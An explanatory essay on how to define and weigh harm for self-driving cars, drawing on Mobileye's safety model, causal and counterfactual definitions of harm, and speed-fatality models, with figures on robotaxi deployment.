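# Defining harm for self-driving cars: speed, delay and the balance between safety and usefulness

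## Why a self-driving car cannot simply be told to avoid harm

A self-driving car is a road vehicle driven entirely by a computer, with no person at the wheel. Several companies now sell rides in such cars, called robotaxis. The people who write or approve the rules for these cars want them to hurt nobody, but an instruction to avoid harm does not work when taken literally. The problem arises even on an ordinary residential street.

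Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving hardware and software for carmakers, explains its approach to safety with the example of a street with cars parked along both kerbs. A child could run out between any two of them, and the sensors would not detect the child until he or she was almost in the road. The safest possible car would drive slowly enough to stop even for a child who shot out on a fast electric bike, but it would block the street, and no human drives like that. People accept a small chance of hitting someone because they want to be able to use the road. Mobileye calls this "reasonable risk", and the law defines it only in part. Driving above the speed limit counts as too risky, but below the limit drivers have to interpret phrases like "drive according to road conditions", which programmers cannot turn into code.

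### Seeing the road and deciding what to do

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides the work of a self-driving car into sensing, planning and acting. Sensing (perception) detects what is around the car, where it is and how fast it is moving. Planning (driving policy) decides what the car does next, such as follow, overtake, yield or wait. Acting turns that decision into steering and braking, which engineers understand well, so the arguments are about sensing and planning. The paper points out that a car whose every component works as designed can still crash into everything around it if its driving decisions are bad.

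Mobileye argues that regulators should treat failures of perception and failures of driving policy differently. Two people asked whether there is a car in front will give the same answer, so perception has a ground truth. Engineers can count the errors, and every error they remove makes the car both safer and better. But the same two people may disagree about whether the car should yield at a junction or take its right of way. One prefers to yield because it seems safer, while the other prefers to go because waiting holds up traffic, and neither has a fact wrong. The right answer depends on what other drivers do next, which depends partly on what the car does. After a crash, the decision looks easier than it was because everybody knows what happened next. A safer driving policy is therefore not always a better one, as the creeping car on the residential street shows.

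The part of this argument about perception is slightly oversimplified. A detector can miss a real person or report one who isn't there. *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024) mentions shop mannequins, humanoid delivery robots and street advertisements with pictures of people as things that current systems struggle to tell from pedestrians. Engineers can reduce the misses by treating every doubtful shape as human, but the car will then brake for posters. Mobileye's claim holds if both kinds of mistake count as errors, but the company's targets count only perception errors that inevitably lead to a crash, which would exclude most needless stops. Perception therefore also involves some of the conflict between safety and usefulness (how well the car reaches its destination in reasonable time without obstructing others). The main distinction still holds,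 because an engineer can check afterwards whether the shape was a person but can't determine from a recording whether 20 mph was too fast for the street.

### No action is absolutely safe

Even if slow traffic is acceptable, a self-driving car cannot always follow a rule never to do anything that could end in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. They give the example of a car in the middle of a multi-lane road with other cars on every side. If it brakes, the car behind may hit it. Accelerating closes the gap in front, steering closes the gap to one side, and if the car holds its course, a neighbouring car may still drift into it. No available action is absolutely safe or gets the car out of this position.

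The rule-writer cannot forbid this position either, because a car will end up in it sooner or later on any highway with more than two lanes. A ban would therefore amount to what the paper calls "staying in the parking lot". Even staying parked would not satisfy the definition, since people also drive into parked cars.

Rear-end crashes persist in the record of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, as one would expect if much of the danger comes from drivers whom the car cannot control. Over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, the company lists 88 front-to-rear crashes between vehicles in which someone reported an injury. That is 48% fewer than the 169 it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. The estimated reduction for crashes at intersections is 96%. These are the company's own figures, they count crashes regardless of fault, and they do not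 show which car was in front.

Avoiding one harm can also cause another. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, told Berk that braking or swerving for small animals such as chipmunks and birds can be dangerous.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker goal. The car should never be part of the cause of an accident, and it should be careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. They turn this goal into Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for safe distances and proper responses. The goal again depends on the word "reasonable", and a strict reading of it can still leave the car stuck. They give the example of a car that may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust speed or position at all. This is a coherent idea of being careful, but in most societies it would leave the car blocking traffic while it waited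 for a gap.

### Constraints and objectives

A programmer can put an instruction into a driving policy as a constraint or as an objective. A safety constraint is a rule the car may not break whatever it would gain by doing so. An objective is a quantity that the policy tries to make as large as possible, choosing among whatever actions the constraints have left. In symbols, if $s$ is the current situation and $A(s)$ is the set of permitted actions, the policy picks

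$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A(s)} Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is a score for how well things go in the long run if the car takes action $a$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues plan with a score of this kind, while their safety rules limit what the car may do, for example by capping its acceleration.

If "avoid harm" enters the formula as a strict constraint, so that $A(s)$ contains only absolutely safe actions, then $A(s)$ is empty on any busy road and the car has no action to choose. If avoiding harm is instead the only objective, the highest-scoring action on the residential street is the slowest one available, which is to stay still.

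The car starts to move once harm is one term among others. A simple score would be

$$Q = -w \cdot I - D$$

where $I$ is the expected number of injuries, $D$ is the expected delay in minutes and $w$ is the number of minutes of delay worth accepting to prevent one injury. A street 200 metres long takes about 22 seconds at 20 mph and about two and a half minutes at a walking pace of 3 mph. With this score, creeping wins only if the injuries it prevents, multiplied by $w$, come to more than about two minutes, and each car stuck behind adds two minutes of its own. A softer constraint, such as a ceiling on the probability of a collision, would also let the car move. But then somebody has to choose the ceiling. Every version that works contains a number, or a word like "reasonable" standing in for one.

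When avoiding harm is an objective weighed against delay, a long enough queue of traffic can justify slightly more risk to a pedestrian. A constraint rules out that trade, which is the argument for using constraints to guard against the worst outcomes. The drawback is that if the constraint's limit is set wrongly, the car will apply the wrong limit every time, however long the queue gets.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who is also Mobileye's chief technology officer, told Berk that the trade-off between safety and speed affects "99% of the moral questions around autonomous vehicles". He said that shifting the settings between the two produces driving that ranges from too reckless to too cautious. Mobileye's public explanation, the 2017 paper and this interview all express the view of one firm. That firm would benefit if a regulator set the reasonable level of risk, because a car that kept to the official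 number would be easier to defend after a crash. But readers can check the argument without trusting Mobileye by working through the example of the hemmed-in car.

### Who can lose, and what

So far, harm has meant a collision. More broadly, harm is any outcome that leaves someone worse off than a stated baseline, so by that definition a car can do harm without touching anyone.

Passengers can be killed or injured in a crash, and they lose time if the car is slow. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers face the same losses, though they did not choose to ride in the car. A robotaxi that stops in the wrong place can also harm people nowhere near it, such as a patient who dies or gets sicker while the car blocks an ambulance. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, an unofficial copy of a report by The Verge on thevergetoday.pages.dev, describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance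 for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. It adds that such delays rarely appear in the crash data that companies must send to the federal government. Waymo's headline comparison with human drivers would not count a blocked ambulance either, because it covers injuries and airbag deployments.

The easiest loss to overlook is access. When a robotaxi refuses a trip, someone who can drive is inconvenienced, but someone who can't may be unable to make the trip at all. In August 2026, Waymo published statements from an officer of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas, who spoke of greater independence for blind riders, and from the head of Epilepsy Foundation Texas, who said much the same about people whose medical conditions limit their driving. Companies choose which praise to publish, but the argument about access doesn't depend on these statements.

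These losses fall on different people. Slowing down on the residential street protects the child but delays the passenger and the traffic behind. Perception errors may also affect people unequally. The bioethicist Peter Singer told Berk that some systems detect dark-skinned pedestrians less reliably. Melissa Cefkin, an anthropologist who has worked with Nissan and Waymo, said in the same article that such choices become ethical once one asks whose interests they serve. Quick routes let a robotaxi company fit in more paid trips, which is a reason not to let the company alone set $w$.

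### Where the cars drive in late 2026

One way to reduce risk is to restrict where the car goes without changing its driving policy. The operating domain is the set of roads, speeds and conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself. Waymo has changed its domain repeatedly this year. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company resumed freeway driving at the end of July after a halt of more than two months. In October, Waymo enlarged its driverless service areas in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). In November, it announced that it was pulling its cars off all US freeways after traffic incidents, according to *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* (FOX 13 News).

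Narrowing the domain in which a self-driving car operates makes it less useful. Using California Public Utilities Commission data, Hubbard puts Waymo's California rides at about 315,000 a week in June, 288,000 in July and August, and 357,000 in September, by which time freeway access had been returning for some weeks. The timing is only suggestive, since other things also changed over the summer.

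Robotaxi services are now large enough for small differences in how the cars are set up to matter. Waymo said earlier in 2026 that it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, and it now operates in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In China, Baidu (2026) reports that its Apollo Go cars covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter. The 30 cities it counts include some, such as London, where the cars are still only being tested. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its Hong Kong stock exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide, another Chinese operator, had more than 1,800 vehicles in 13 countries by the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026).

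### The decisions a rule-writer has to take

Someone chooses the numbers for all of these cars, either a regulator openly or an engineer in a settings file. The order of the choices matters because each one depends on the earlier ones.

1. Decide what counts as harm, to whom, and against what baseline. On the residential street, that includes deciding whether a queue of late drivers has suffered a harm or only a nuisance.
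2. Set a rate of exchange between injury and lost time. Refusing to name one does not help, since any speed above zero implies one.
3. Choose the speed, which governs both how far the car travels before it can stop and how long everyone waits.
4. Pick the limits that become constraints, and state what the car may assume about other people's driving.
5. Say which rule gives way when two of them conflict, as when a car can pass a cyclist safely only by crossing a solid line.
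6. Look for the harm that the resulting caution does, including where the car stops when it cannot go on.
7. Test the result. Mobileye's advice to regulators is to define a failure before deciding how often one is tolerable, and it suggests starting from roughly the human rate, which it puts at one failure in about 500,000 miles.

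## Deciding what counts as harm

Carmakers already have an official definition of harm in ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems in mass-produced road vehicles. The standard's vocabulary, published in *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), defines harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons", as reproduced in the online Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어*.

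Under that definition, delay does not count as harm. A passenger who misses a flight because her car drove so slowly past every parked van has lost something, but her health is intact, as is that of the drivers stuck behind her. A crash that wrecks two cars but injures nobody does not count as harm either.

The narrow definition is useful because the standard defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and engineers can estimate both for injuries without asking what would otherwise have happened. But it leaves gaps, because a hazard under the standard is a potential source of harm that comes from a malfunction. Even if a patient dies because a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, the robotaxi is not a hazard under the standard if it was designed to stop there.

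The definition is also based only on the outcome. A car that fractures its passenger's wrist by braking has caused an injury, whether it braked for a lorry or a plastic bag. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to ask what would have happened if the car had not braked.

### What would have happened otherwise

Philosophers have a definition built on that question, called the counterfactual comparative account. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe it as the most widely accepted definition of harm. An action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, put the idea into three conditions. Let $u$ be a number for how good an outcome is for the person (its utility). Then an action $x$ harms her if, for some alternative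 action $x'$:

- C1: $x$ happened, and the outcome was $o$.
- C2: If $x'$ had happened instead, the outcome would have been $o'$.
- C3: $u(o) < u(o')$.

If harm means being worse off than in the alternative, delay counts as harm, because the passenger would have been better off in a faster car. This definition also distinguishes between two cases in which braking breaks a passenger's wrist. Braking for a lorry does not harm the passenger, because not braking would have been worse, but braking for a plastic bag does, because the passenger would have been better off if the car had kept going.

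In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley singled out two of the account's well-known problems as very serious. One is preemption, where a second cause would have done the same damage if the first had not. In Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack made him no worse off and, by C3, did not harm him. Similarly, a robotaxi might knock down a cyclist a second before a speeding van would have hit him just as hard. By C3 the robotaxi did not harm him, but few people would accept that as a defence.

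The other problem is that C1 to C3 don't distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit him. Suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so all three conditions hold, but it sounds odd to say that Batman harmed him. The problem is worse for driving because it comes up on nearly every trip. A car that drives at 20 mph when it could have driven at 21 delivers its passenger slightly later, and so harms her under these conditions. A rule against harm would therefore forbid nearly every trip.

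Whether something counts as harm seems to depend on what people expect. Beckers and colleagues compare the golf clubs example with a customer who decides not to tip. It is natural to say that he harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The causes and effects are the same in both places, so causation alone can't explain why the verdicts differ.

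### Adding a better test of causation and a default

Beckers and colleagues therefore replace the simple "what if" test in C2 with a more careful test of causation. They also add a threshold of well-being, and an outcome can be a harm only if it falls below that threshold.

The test uses a causal model, which is a set of variables. Some variables take their values from outside the model, and each of the rest has an equation showing how it depends on other variables. To work out what would have happened if an action had been different, the modeller replaces that action's equation with a fixed value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

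For Batman, let $H$ be 1 if he has a heart attack, $S$ be 1 if he dies of it, $C$ be 1 if the cannonball hits him, $K$ be 1 if the cannonball kills him, and $D$ be 1 if he is dead. The equations are

$$S = H, \qquad K = C \land \lnot S, \qquad D = S \lor K$$

The middle equation means that the cannonball kills him only if the heart attack hasn't already. If we remove the heart attack and recalculate, the cannonball kills him, so he dies either way. But the cannonball did not actually kill him. If we hold that fact fixed ($K = 0$) and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack was a cause of his death.

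In general, $x$ rather than $x'$ causes $o$ rather than $o'$ if $x$ and $o$ both happened and changing $x$ to $x'$, while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, would have changed the outcome to $o'$. The set may be empty, in which case this is the ordinary test of C2. A further condition excludes irrelevant parts of compound causes.

The model also gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and it includes a default utility $d$, the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An action $x$ with outcome $o$ then harms a person if two conditions hold:

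- H1: $u(o) < d$.
- H2: There are an alternative action $x'$ and an outcome $o'$ such that $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$, and $u(o) < u(o')$.

It strictly harms her if, for the same alternative, a third condition holds:

- H3: $u(o) \le u(o'')$, where $o''$ is the outcome that $x'$ would really have led to, with nothing held fixed.

Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so the default is life without them, and he isn't harmed because he is no worse off than that. If he were the long-serving caddie of a professional golfer who had bought him clubs every season, the default would include the clubs, and not getting them would harm him.

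A default alone would not be enough to define harm, because sometimes nobody can reach it. Beckers and colleagues mention surgery that can give only temporary relief from a disease. The patient is still worse off than the default of being healthy, but the surgeon had nothing better to offer, so H2 is not met and the operation did no harm. Similarly, a robotaxi in a solid traffic jam does not harm its passenger by being late if no way of driving would have got her there sooner.

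### Bob and the safety fence

The paper's main example is an autonomous car on a highway whose driver, Bob, is allowed to take his attention off the road. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead. The manufacturer's standard allows a driver 10 seconds to take over after an alert, but the collision is 8 seconds away. The software steers the car into the safety fence, which injures Bob less badly than hitting the stationary vehicle would have.

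Beckers and colleagues assign a value of 1 to no injury, 0.5 to hitting the fence and 0 to hitting the vehicle. The manufacturer has programmed only two options for such cases, steering into the fence ($F = 1$) or doing nothing ($F = 0$). If the default is that Bob is unhurt, then $d = 1$.

H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1. H2 also holds. If we hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary vehicle, Bob would have hit nothing and been unhurt if the car hadn't steered into the fence. Steering into the fence therefore caused a result of 0.5 rather than 1, so the car harmed him. But if we hold nothing fixed, the car would have hit the vehicle if it had done nothing, an outcome worth 0. Since 0.5 is more than 0, H3 fails and the harm is not strict. The manufacturer can admit that the car harmed Bob and argue that it was right to do so.

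Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back again without a collision. In the model, this gives $F$ a third value, 2, for "alert Bob". If he is right about his driving, the alert would have led to an outcome of 1. Compared with that option, H3 also holds, so the car strictly harmed him.

The two verdicts differ only because the list of things the car might have done has changed. The definition does not settle who is right, and Beckers and colleagues don't claim that it does, but it does show which two questions the parties would have to argue about. The first is factual: whether Bob would have frozen for 10 seconds. If so, the alert would have ended in the worse collision and the harm is again not strict. The second is whether a manufacturer can escape a finding of strict harm by never building the option in. It surely shouldn't be able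 to, so crash investigators need a list of options that the manufacturer did not write.

Bob's swerve also endangers drivers in the oncoming lane, whom the calculation leaves out. The definition applies to one person at a time, so each of those drivers would need a separate calculation.

### The late passenger

The same conditions can be applied to delay. Suppose a passenger values arriving on time at 1 and arriving ten minutes late at 0.95. The car could get her there on time at its normal speed, but it drives slowly and she arrives ten minutes late.

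If the default is 1, her outcome is below it, so H1 holds. H2 holds because driving slowly rather than normally made her late rather than on time, which is worse for her. H3 also holds, because nothing would have gone wrong at normal speed, so the slow car strictly harms her.

If the default is 0.95, the slow driving still makes the passenger just as late. But her outcome is also worth 0.95, which is not below the default, so H1 fails and the car has only failed to benefit her. Choosing that default amounts to ruling that passengers must put up with ten minutes' delay, but that an eleventh minute would be a harm.

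Now suppose that at normal speed the car would have hit a van pulling out of a side road, an outcome worth 0.3 to the passenger. On the counterfactual account, the slow car did her no harm, because she would have been worse off at normal speed. With a default of 1, however, the car harmed her under H1 to H3. Since the crash did not happen, we can hold "no crash" fixed and change the speed to normal, in which case she arrives on time. Driving slowly therefore caused an outcome worth 0.95 rather than 1. But the car did not strictly harm her, because the real alternative was the crash, and 0.95 is more than 0.3.

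That seems a fair description, since she did lose ten minutes, even though she has every reason to be glad of it. But this depends on the modeller treating the crash as a separate variable. If "crash" is just one possible value of the outcome, there is nothing to hold fixed. The only alternative to being late is then an outcome valued at 0.3, so the slow car does no harm of any kind.

H1 to H3 are also hard to apply in practice, because they sort trips after they are over and the car has to choose its speed beforehand. Nobody knows in advance whether a van will pull out. On most trips none does, and the same slow driving is strict harm.

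### Which driver is the baseline?

Richens and colleagues have a definition that a machine can use beforehand. They also start from the counterfactual account, but instead of a default level of well-being they use a default action. If $o$ is the actual outcome and $\bar{o}$ is what the default action would have led to, the harm is

$$h = \max\{0,\; u(\bar{o}) - u(o)\}$$

and the benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. Where it is uncertain what would have happened, they take an average over the possibilities.

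They illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, so they look the same in outcome statistics. But treatment 1 kills nobody who would have lived without it, while treatment 2 kills a fifth of the patients who would have lived untreated, or 10% of all patients.

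Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers have the same limitation. Waymo's count of front-to-rear injury crashes and its estimate for human drivers are both totals, so they don't show how many of the people hurt in Waymo's crashes would not have been hurt if a human had been driving.

Richens and colleagues prove a more general result about scores that depend only on actions and outcomes, such as a simple sum of injuries and minutes of delay. Under mild conditions, for any such score there is some change in circumstances after which the best-scoring action is needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would do at least as well on average with less harm. The proof does not show how likely such a change is.

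For a self-driving car, the default action has to be somebody's way of driving. The slow car does its passenger 0.05 of harm if the default is a hurried commuter, who would have got her there on time, and none if it is a nervous driver, who would have been just as late. British law sets the standard of a careful and competent driver, but careful drivers also differ over how fast to pass a row of parked vans. The default could also be a driver who keeps exactly to the posted limit, or no ride at all. Compared with no ride, even a late arrival is probably a benefit.

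The verdicts on the late passenger vary accordingly:

| Baseline | If normal speed would have been safe | If normal speed would have ended in the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual account, compared with normal speed | Harm | No harm |
| Default utility of 1 | Strict harm | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Default utility of 0.95 | No harm | No harm |
| Default action: normal speed | Harm of 0.05 | No harm, and a benefit of 0.65 |
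| Default action: slow driving | No harm | No harm |

Richens and colleagues can also count the ten lost minutes in the crash case as harm, because they allow a modeller to ignore some of the routes by which an action affects the outcome. If the modeller leaves out the effect of speed on the crash, the slow car does 0.05 of what they call direct harm, although its total harm is zero. They regard the two figures as answers to different questions. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller another way to tailor the result, since there is no rule for choosing which routes to ignore.

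The choice of default also changes what the car does. Richens and colleagues suggest that a machine should maximise

$$V = u - \lambda h$$

where $\lambda$ measures how averse it is to causing harm. Take $\lambda = 1$, and let $p$ be the probability that normal speed ends in the crash. If normal speed is the default, driving slowly scores $0.95 - 0.05(1-p)$ on average and normal speed scores $1 - 0.7p$, so the car slows down only when $p$ is above about 13%. If slow driving is the default, it scores 0.95, while normal speed scores $1 - 0.7p - 0.65p$, and the car slows down whenever $p$ is above about 4%. Between 4% and 13%, the car simply does what the default driver would do. These probabilities are absurdly high for a real street, because the invented utilities make a crash only 14 times as bad as a ten-minute delay. But with any utilities there will be a range of cases that the default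 decides.

### Can the default driver do no harm?

Beckers and colleagues object that on this approach a default action can never harm anyone. They imagine a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient, who then has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor harmed the patient. But if following clinical guidelines is the default, the doctor's action is no different from the default, so the harm is counted as zero. Likewise, if the default is to drive carefully at 20 mph, a car that does so and hits a child has not harmed the child under this approach.

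Richens and colleagues call this a misconception. They say that no action is harmful compared with itself, and that using an action as the default for comparison doesn't mean it is good conduct. Comparing the medicine with no medicine shows whether it harmed the patient, while comparing the doctor's actions with the guidelines shows whether she was negligent.

The reply is sound, but it requires regulators to use at least two baselines. If they used one default driver for all purposes, they would not count any injury caused by a car that drove exactly like that driver. The natural comparison is with the car not being there when deciding whether it harmed the child, and with a careful driver when deciding whether it drove badly.

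A default utility avoids this problem but has others. Richens et al. describe a man with one dollar. A thief takes some money from his credit card, and a sympathetic colleague then gives him the same amount. If the default is one dollar, he does not end up below it, so the theft does not count as harm.

They also give an example in which holding facts fixed leads to the wrong answer. A soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put and the soldier is shot. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so by H1 and H2 the officer harmed him, even though he would actually have been shot either way.

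The car hemmed in on a multi-lane road can be in the same position. If it holds its course, a neighbouring car will drift into it, and if it brakes, the car behind will hit it just as hard. It holds its course, and the neighbour hits it. If we hold fixed the fact that the car behind did not hit it, braking would have saved the passenger, so under the definition the car harmed her. The harm is even strict, because the real alternative was equally bad and H3 allows ties. By the same reasoning, braking would also have counted as strict harm, so the definition does not help in choosing what the car should do.

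Another drawback is that H1 to H3 can take a lot of calculation to apply. This requires searching through the alternative actions and the sets of facts that one might hold fixed, and the search grows quickly with the size of the model. Beckers and colleagues expect that models of harm will be small enough for this not to matter. Richens and colleagues doubt it, pointing out that even a simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions. The speeds available to a car also form a continuous range. The definition looks better suited to an inquiry after a crash than to software that has to decide in a fraction of a second.

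### Who may set the default

Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default. They accept that reasonable people will disagree, and see it as an advantage that their definition makes the disagreement explicit. In one of their examples, a hospital uses a system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than human doctors, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family says a human would probably have caught it. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with other results the policy could have produced. A robotaxi company with a good overall record could say the same to the family of someone its car hit but a human driver would have avoided.

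The company has an interest in a low default because a lower default means fewer harms to report. Passengers have the opposite interest and would favor an arrival time of 1 for every trip, but that value would make every delay that a faster drive could have avoided count as a harm.

Promises can settle some of these cases. Richens and colleagues vary the golf-club story so that a shop clerk withholds the clubs from a customer who has already paid, which makes receiving them the default. An arrival time quoted in an app before the passenger accepts the ride seems to set a default in the same way, at least if the company presents it as more than a guess. Similarly, a robotaxi that refuses a trip to a blind rider harms her if the service has promised to carry the public, but only fails to benefit her if the default is that she has no car.

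Pedestrians and cyclists have not agreed to any terms, so a company cannot set their default by contract. Their natural default is to be unhurt, and a public authority should set it. The right default is less clear for drivers stuck behind a slow robotaxi. They have not agreed to any terms either, but they are not entitled to an empty road. A plausible default for them is the ordinary flow of traffic at that hour, which would have to vary with the circumstances. Beckers and colleagues allow for this by letting the default depend on context, so a ten-minute delay might be a harm on a dry afternoon but not in snow.

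Whoever sets the baseline for measuring harm should also have to publish it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an observer cannot work out from an AI system's behaviour alone how much harm its decisions cause according to its internal model. The result applies to systems that act on a learned model of the world, and nobody has shown that it covers every robotaxi. But it suggests that regulators will have to ask the company what baseline a car uses, because they can't find out by watching the car.

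### Dropping the concept or building on it

Bradley concluded that the concept of harm is beyond repair. Beckers and colleagues quote him calling it "a Frankensteinian jumble" that should be replaced by better-behaved notions. A programmer of self-driving cars can do this by writing "injury" and "minutes late" into the software instead of "harm". Both are easier to measure than harm, and nobody needs to decide whether a late passenger has been harmed or has only missed a benefit.

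The word "harm" is harder to avoid in law than in software. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, by Beckers and colleagues' count, and a negligence claim requires proof that harm occurred. Bradley's advice is good for programmers, but it won't help courts and regulators, who will still have to decide whether a car harmed someone.

Some researchers want to put the causal definition into the code as well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a mathematical guarantee of safety. This would need a world model describing how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification stating which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. Many such specifications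 would need a definition of harm, and the paper offers a version of the default-utility definition. Joseph Halpern is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent endorsement.

Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition "just a starting point" and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be very hard. Their simplified version keeps the default but leaves out strict harm, and it tests causation only by asking what would have happened if the action had been different, with nothing held fixed. Taken literally, that brings back the problem of preemption. Steering Bob into the fence would not count as harm, because doing nothing would have been worse, and neither would knocking down the cyclist just before the van would have. A specification for a real car would need the full test of causation and a way to handle the hemmed-in car.

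For self-driving cars, the same paper uses a "rulebook", a set of rules in order of priority, rather than the causal definition. The car in its example also has a smaller core of safety rules for situations the designers did not plan for. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a task-specific definition of safety is often enough for systems built for a single task, while general-purpose assistants may need a broad definition of harm. For driving, they mention behaving lawfully and appropriately and avoiding physical harm to others, which is close to where ISO started.

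They also warn that a convenient proxy for harm can stop matching actual harm once a machine is strongly optimised to minimise the proxy. Injuries alone are such a proxy, which is why delay has to count too. But H1 to H3 only determine whether each person is harmed. The car would also need a measure of how much harm each person suffers and a way to add it up across everyone on the road.

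## Weighing injuries against lost time

Transport departments have weighed deaths against delays for decades when deciding which roads to build and what speed limits to set. They put a price on each death and each hour of delay, then look for the option with the lowest total cost. The same method can be used to choose a speed for a self-driving car, if someone can estimate how much the danger increases with speed.

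### How deaths rise with speed

Most estimates use the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson set out in his thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (2004). If the average speed on a road changes from $v_0$ to $v_1$, the number of fatal accidents changes from $Y_0$ to

$$Y_1 = Y_0\left(\frac{v_1}{v_0}\right)^4$$

The exponent is 3 for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, and 2 for all crashes with injuries. The Global Road Safety Facility's *Speed Management Tool* gives the resulting rule of thumb that 1% more speed means about 4% more fatal crashes. If traffic slows by 10%, fatal crashes fall by about 34%, since $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. Deaths fall slightly further because slower crashes also kill fewer people each.

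Nilsson took his exponents from physics. Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, compared them with results from real roads after a change in the speed limit or its enforcement, using data at least partly from after 2000. They left out speed humps, which change the road as well as the speed. Their best estimate of the exponent is 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury accidents. An exponent of 5.5 means that reducing speed by 10% prevents about 44% of deaths.

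They had only 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury accidents, and the individual results vary widely. On roads with traffic at around 55 km/h, the exponents for injury accidents ran from about 1.4 to about 10. A second model also fits their data very well. In this exponential model, the effect depends on how many km/h the traffic loses and not on the percentage:

$$Y_1 = Y_0\,e^{\beta(v_1 - v_0)}$$

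For deaths, $\beta$ is about 0.08. The two models nearly agree about fast roads but not about slow ones:

| Change in speed | Power model (exponent 5.5) | Exponential model ($\beta$ = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 60 km/h | 89% fewer deaths | 91% fewer deaths |
| 30 to 20 km/h | 89% fewer deaths | 55% fewer deaths |

The estimates for deaths all come from roads where traffic averaged more than 50 km/h before the change, so they can't show which model is right for a residential street. An earlier review, *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, 2009), found smaller effects in urban areas than in rural ones, which is evidence against using the largest exponents in cities.

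These figures describe the average speed of all traffic, while the maker of a self-driving car chooses the speed of one vehicle. Elvik and colleagues therefore reanalysed three Australian studies that compared the speeds of drivers who crashed and drivers who didn't. The danger rose with a driver's own speed in much the same way, though perhaps slightly less steeply. But the original studies did not account for differences between the drivers, and people who speed may be worse drivers in other ways.

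Elvik and colleagues also suggest that better safety equipment could make speed matter more. An old car might have crashed at both 50 and 55 km/h, whereas a car that brakes harder might stop in time at 50 but not at 55. They support this conjecture with only a few data points. If it is right, the exponent could be higher for a self-driving car with quick reactions than for human-driven traffic.

### What speed does to a pedestrian

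The power model combines two effects of higher speed, which makes crashes both more frequent and more severe. For pedestrians, researchers can study severity separately by estimating how likely someone is to die when a car hits them at a given speed. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025) estimates this from 202 US crashes. Monfort and Mueller work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body.

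A pedestrian hit at 20 mph (32 km/h) has about a 1% risk of death, and the risk rises to 19% at 35 mph (56 km/h), according to a summary of *How Tall Vehicles and Fast Speeds Increase Pedestrian Risks* (2024). Above 50 mph, it is more than 80%. But even at 20 mph, a pedestrian has a 46% chance of at least a moderate injury, such as a broken bone or concussion, so a calculation that counts only deaths will miss most of the harm at the speeds where robotaxis encounter pedestrians.

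The risk at a given speed also depends on the vehicle's height. According to the IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*, a struck pedestrian's risk of serious injury rises from 9% at 15 mph to 52% at 35 mph with a car of median height, and more steeply with a pickup. A company that puts the same driving software into a taller vehicle will therefore probably need to lower the vehicle's speed to keep the risk the same.

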